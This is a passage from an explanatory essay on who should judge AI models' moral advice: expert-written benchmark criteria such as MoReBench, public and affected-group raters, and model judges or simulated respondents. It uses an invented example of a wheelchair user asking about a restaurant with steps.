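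The loss was largely reversible. The researchers took versions of one model that had almost completely lost both abilities and gave them a little extra training in matching answers to perspectives. Both abilities rose to over 90 percent, while the model mostly kept its new default. The model could relearn the other view quickly only because the researchers knew which view was missing, so developers can't do the same for a complaint that their annotators never had a chance to make.

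The experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas companies usually train their models on many goals at once. It also concerned values on which reasonable people differ, so it shows how a perspective can disappear, but not that the model lost moral knowledge.

Dierking and colleagues propose that developers decide how often each perspective should appear in a model's answers and penalize the model for deviating from that target. In two preliminary tests, this moved the model's answers closer to the target. The method seems sensible for individualism and collectivism, where neither side has to be mistaken. But suppose developers set the target for the woman's question to match their ten annotators, only two of whom objected. The chatbot would then tell four women out of five to take their boss's comments as a compliment, even though it should tell none of them that if the two annotators were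 right.

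## Whose judgment should decide whether an AI system answers moral questions well?

A company could catch the advice about the compliment before releasing the chatbot by testing it on questions like the woman's. Developers usually test models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. Nobody disputes the answer key for arithmetic, but for moral questions somebody has to judge which answers are good. A developer can turn to academic ethicists, the public, the people a question affects, or another AI model for that judgment.

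### Fifty-three ethicists and their criteria

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues relied on ethicists to write the scoring criteria for *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. Because people can reasonably reach different conclusions about such cases, the benchmark scores a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. For each dilemma, an ethicist listed at least 20 things that good reasoning would include or avoid and weighted each from 1 to 3, and a second ethicist reviewed the list. An answer that meets every criterion scores 100.

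Expert criteria have advantages. Few people who rate an answer in a minute or two would think of 20 considerations. Experts can also apply the criteria consistently. When two of them separately checked models' answers against the criteria, their agreement was 0.75 out of a possible 1. And the criteria penalize plain errors that a casual reader may miss if the answer sounds wise, such as advice to break the law or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasons given.

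But consistency is easy to achieve when one person supplies all the answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on training cases. It needed a definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed and could only approximate the advice of whoever had trained it.

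Chiu and colleagues wanted their scoring to avoid favouring one side, so they tested it. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. However, this means that if one of the conclusions is wrong, a good argument for it will score about as well as a good argument for the right one.

The benchmark also can't detect when a model fails to consider something that neither ethicist thought of. Of the 53 experts, 74 percent were men and 55 percent came from the United States. The researchers also filtered out scenarios that contained discrimination, bias, vulgarity or other undesirable content. They had good reason not to make people work on upsetting material, but if the filter worked, a model's score is weak evidence of how it would answer somebody who had suffered discrimination.

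### An answer that scores 90

Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair tells a chatbot that her friends have booked a birthday dinner at a restaurant with four steps at the door. They have offered to carry her up in her chair. She asks whether it would be selfish to ask them to go somewhere else. The chatbot replies that her friends obviously care about her and that rebooking for twelve people would be a lot of trouble, so the kindest thing would be to accept their help graciously.

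The ethicists' criteria for this dilemma are worth 20 points in total. The answer considers everyone's interests, explains how it weighs them and makes a clear recommendation. It loses only two points, for not looking for a compromise. Another chatbot tells her that the request isn't selfish and helps her word it, but hardly mentions the friends' trouble and loses four points.

Ten wheelchair users then read both answers, and eight call the first one demeaning. They say it treats getting through the door as a favour for which she should be grateful. They add that her friends might drop her, and that she couldn't leave early without asking them to carry her out. The ethicists are persuaded and add a criterion worth three points, that the answer should treat getting in without being carried as a reasonable thing to expect. (All these figures are invented, and the scoring is simpler than MoReBench's.)

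| Advice | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the help graciously | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 23 (78%) |
| Ask for another restaurant | 16 of 20 (80%) | 19 of 23 (83%) |

The new criterion reverses the order of the two answers. Nobody could have told from the original 90 percent that anything was missing, because a benchmark records failures only on its written criteria. The answer that most of the wheelchair users found demeaning still gets a respectable-looking 78 percent, because points for good organization can offset those lost for an insult. An evaluator could avoid this by making some criteria compulsory, so that an answer fails if it doesn't meet them.

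The eight wheelchair users could be wrong, and two of the ten disagreed with them. Perhaps those two have friends who often carry them, so being carried seems ordinary to them. But the ethicists can check the point about falling and can see for themselves that a person who has to be carried out can't easily leave. An ethicist might also have thought of the missing criterion on her own, especially if she used a wheelchair.

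AI models may also raise moral considerations that ethicists leave out. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had 11 models write their own criteria for MoReBench's dilemmas. They compared these with the ethicists' criteria on 100 dilemmas, chosen because the ethicists seemed to have the most to add on them. Even so, they counted 5,748 points that only the models included and 2,542 that only the ethicists did. The models led by 50 to 4 on respect for dignity and by 47 to 4 on humiliation or shame. These totals combine the comparisons for all 11 models, and Zhu and Lazar used other models to help identify and classify the points, but the results still give reason to doubt that ethicists' lists are complete.

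A criterion about dignity helps only if whoever applies it can recognize an insult. The advice to accept help graciously is warm and polite, so an examiner who has never thought about being carried might give it full marks for respecting the woman's dignity.

Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44 percent of the ethicists' criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. Many criteria were too specific or required several things at once. After models rewrote them, the average score of the 13 models tested rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar reasonably conclude that the old scores understated how well models reason. But the rule could exclude what the wheelchair users know, because the criterion about the steps will look too specific if most people who write otherwise good answers have never had to be carried into a building.

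### Asking the public

Developers can also skip the criteria and ask ordinary people which answers they think are better. Danica Dillion and colleagues did this in a study published in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas sent to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

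The raters may have been responding partly to style, since GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah did. A similar dispute followed an earlier study by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. A representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's higher, though the human evaluations came from undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to GPT-4's writing style.

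In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls it "wrongheaded" to assume that crowd workers' casual judgments are on average more reliable than those of the columnist, Kwame Anthony Appiah. Raters who read quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought.

If Marcus is right, experts should be harder to impress. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave some of Appiah's dilemmas to academics and clergy, as well as to business students and people recruited online. They used an older model, GPT-4, and only dilemmas published in the column after the model's release. In Dillion's study, GPT-4o may have seen some of the dilemmas during training. The online recruits preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's 60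 percent of the time, the experts 56 percent and the business students 51 percent. But only 11 experts made this comparison, too few to tell whether they had a real preference.

In a larger experiment, Meincke and colleagues showed 423 people both pieces of advice. Those who didn't know which piece came from GPT-4 chose it 54 percent of the time, and those who did chose it 47 percent, so people's choices changed with the label.

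Averaging the ratings of a representative sample also can't reveal an error that most people make, or one that only a small group would notice. Suppose one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair. If all the wheelchair users in a sample rate the advice to accept help graciously 1 out of 7, and everyone else rates it 6, the average is 5.95, so the wheelchair users' objection barely changes the result even though the sample represents them accurately.

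People may also misjudge how much a question matters to someone else. Meincke and colleagues described the dilemmas where GPT-4's advice did worst after people had read it as less emotionally loaded than the rest. One was about moving unattended beach gear, and another was about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. A reader whose ancestors were enslaved might find the second more emotionally loaded than the first.

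### Asking the people affected

To find out whether groups judge answers differently, researchers need enough raters from each group. For the 2023 *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Most such projects use three to five raters per conversation. The researchers balanced their recruits by age and by race or ethnicity, removed 19 whose work seemed careless, and published the others' individual ratings. They also had a safety expert rate every conversation, so anyone can look for answers that the expert approved but many members of one group didn't.

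*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues 2025) was a follow-up study about images involving several of the same researchers. It recruited 637 people from 30 groups, such as Black women under 28, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images alongside their prompts. Each person judged how harmful an image was to them and how harmful others would find it. When a Black rater was compared with a White rater, the probability that the Black rater reported greater harm to themselves was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55. These probabilities fell to 0.53 and 0.52 when people judged the harm to others.

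These differences are modest, and groups might differ less about ordinary images, since the researchers chose ones that had divided trained safety raters. Raters as a whole also disagreed a lot, with agreement of only 0.24, although judging harm is harder than checking an answer against a list. Combining identities revealed more than looking at each separately. Young Black raters agreed with one another noticeably more than with everyone else, a pattern that was much weaker for Black raters or young raters as a whole.

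Neither dataset can establish that a group is right. Someone may find an image harmful because she sees an insult that others miss, or because she dislikes nudity. The questions also limit what a rater can report. In DICES, the questions about bias were mainly meant to catch content that incites hatred against a person or group. The advice to accept help graciously does not incite hatred, so a wheelchair user who found it demeaning might have had to choose "other". The researchers may also have recruited very few wheelchair users, because they balanced their raters by age, gender and ethnicity but not by disability.

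In both projects, researchers at or working with Google decided what people would rate and what to ask them. If disabled people led an evaluation, they could choose the questions as well as judge the answers. Someone whose friends had carried her into a restaurant could include that dilemma in the test. She and others could write the criteria before any ethicist saw them, and could decide that an answer fails if it makes somebody's access to a building depend on her gratitude.

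Wheelchair users' evaluation would also have gaps. They might overlook what an answer implies about deaf people and give too little weight to a restaurant owner who can't afford a ramp. Ethicists could help by asking whether the criteria would still seem fair if someone else were paying.

### When a model does the marking

Ethicists wrote MoReBench's criteria, but a model, GPT-oss-120b, marked most of the answers. Chiu and colleagues chose it after testing several models against human experts on 7,176 judgments about whether an answer met a criterion. They compared the models by F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and would be 100 if a model always agreed with the experts. GPT-5 scored highest, at 77.5, but cost $156 to run, while GPT-oss-120b scored 76.3 and cost $1.91.

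These figures are cautious because the researchers calculated a score for each of five categories of answer and reported the lowest. But the figures measure only whether a model applies the criteria as the experts would. If the experts left out the criterion about the steps, even a perfect model judge would score the advice to accept help graciously at 90 percent.

Developers could instead ask a model to rate the answer as a wheelchair user, which would cost much less than finding ten real wheelchair users. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested such simulated respondents and drew on standpoint epistemology to explain what goes wrong. They told four models to answer questions as members of 16 groups in the United States, then compared the answers with those of real members of each group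 and those of outsiders imitating them. The study included 3,200 people.

The models often sounded more like the imitators than like actual members of the groups. For each of the four models, the researchers compared answers about what it is like to be a member of each group in six ways. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, and in 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model began by saying it might not be able to "visually observe the nuances" of the border, though real people with impaired vision presumably have views on immigration that don't concern their sight.

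Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training. Online text rarely states its author's identity, and a phrase like "a blind person" often appears in text by somebody who isn't blind. This explains why the models most often misportrayed White people on this question, in 23 of 24 comparisons, a result that would otherwise be hard to reconcile with a theory about marginalization. White people seldom mention their race, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others.

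The models also gave less varied answers than people did. Across 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five ratings. A hundred simulated wheelchair users might therefore all object to the chatbot's advice, or all approve of it, and the developer wouldn't learn that real wheelchair users disagree with one another. Raising the setting that controls randomness helped a little, but GPT-4 produced nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

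Wang and colleagues also have a moral objection that would hold even if the simulation were accurate. Other people have long spoken for disabled people, for instance in studies that blindfolded sighted volunteers instead of recruiting blind ones.

However, the models date from 2023, and Wang and colleagues only predict that newer ones will have the same problems if developers train them in the same way. They found no misportrayal when people and models labelled messages as toxic or reworded them positively, because identity made little difference to the answers. They think simulated raters may be acceptable for some labelling that would otherwise cost too much. That seems reasonable once a developer has checked the simulation against real people. She should repeat the check for new kinds of question, because a simulated wheelchair user, for example, is most likely to miss problems that wheelchair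 users haven't yet written about.

### If every examiner has a position

All four kinds of examiner judge from a particular position. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that language models do too, and that people should stop describing the problem as bias. Something is biased only relative to a standard. A court auditing a hiring program can use anti-discrimination law, but no similar standard exists for most of what a chatbot writes. They would rather ask what position a model's answers come from, who put the model in that position and who can challenge it. They also reject Neuman's suggestion that a model might offer a "view from everywhere", because its text, raters and instructions all come from particular places.

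They illustrate the point with websites that require real names. An engineer can try to make such a rule less biased, but someone still has to decide what counts as a real name and whether the site needs the rule. Similarly, a developer can remove every statistical bias from the scores for the restaurant question without asking who decided that the friends' trouble was worth four points.

Moral questions can have correct answers even if everyone who judges them has a position. Ten people who watch a car crash from different corners all have a position, and some of them are still wrong about who had the green light. Murray-Rust and colleagues are most convincing about cultural matters, such as whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. Advice about the restaurant is different because it can be wrong about the danger of carrying someone up steps, and it can give the woman's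 wishes less weight than her friends' for no good reason. As with the bias paradox, if every verdict merely expressed a position, the developer could answer the wheelchair users by saying that he had a position too.

A benchmark can aim at the correct answer, but its developers can't claim to have reached it just because they are experts or because they asked everyone. No single group should write the whole answer key. People who have been in a situation are usually best able to say what an answer has left out, and ethicists are well placed to check whether the resulting criteria conflict. When the two groups disagree, the developers should ask both for their reasons, share them, and have both groups score the answer again. If they still disagree, the developers should publish both scores. The public can say whether people will understand and accept the advice, but popularity shouldn't override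 a well-founded objection.

Models can then grade most answers, provided that somebody tests them on the right cases. Chiu and colleagues reported their judge's worst result across three models and two kinds of dilemma. A developer could likewise report the worst result across groups of people, for example by measuring how often the judge agrees with wheelchair users about answers that they found demeaning but most other people liked. A judge that agreed with the experts 95 percent of the time overall could still get nearly all of those answers wrong.
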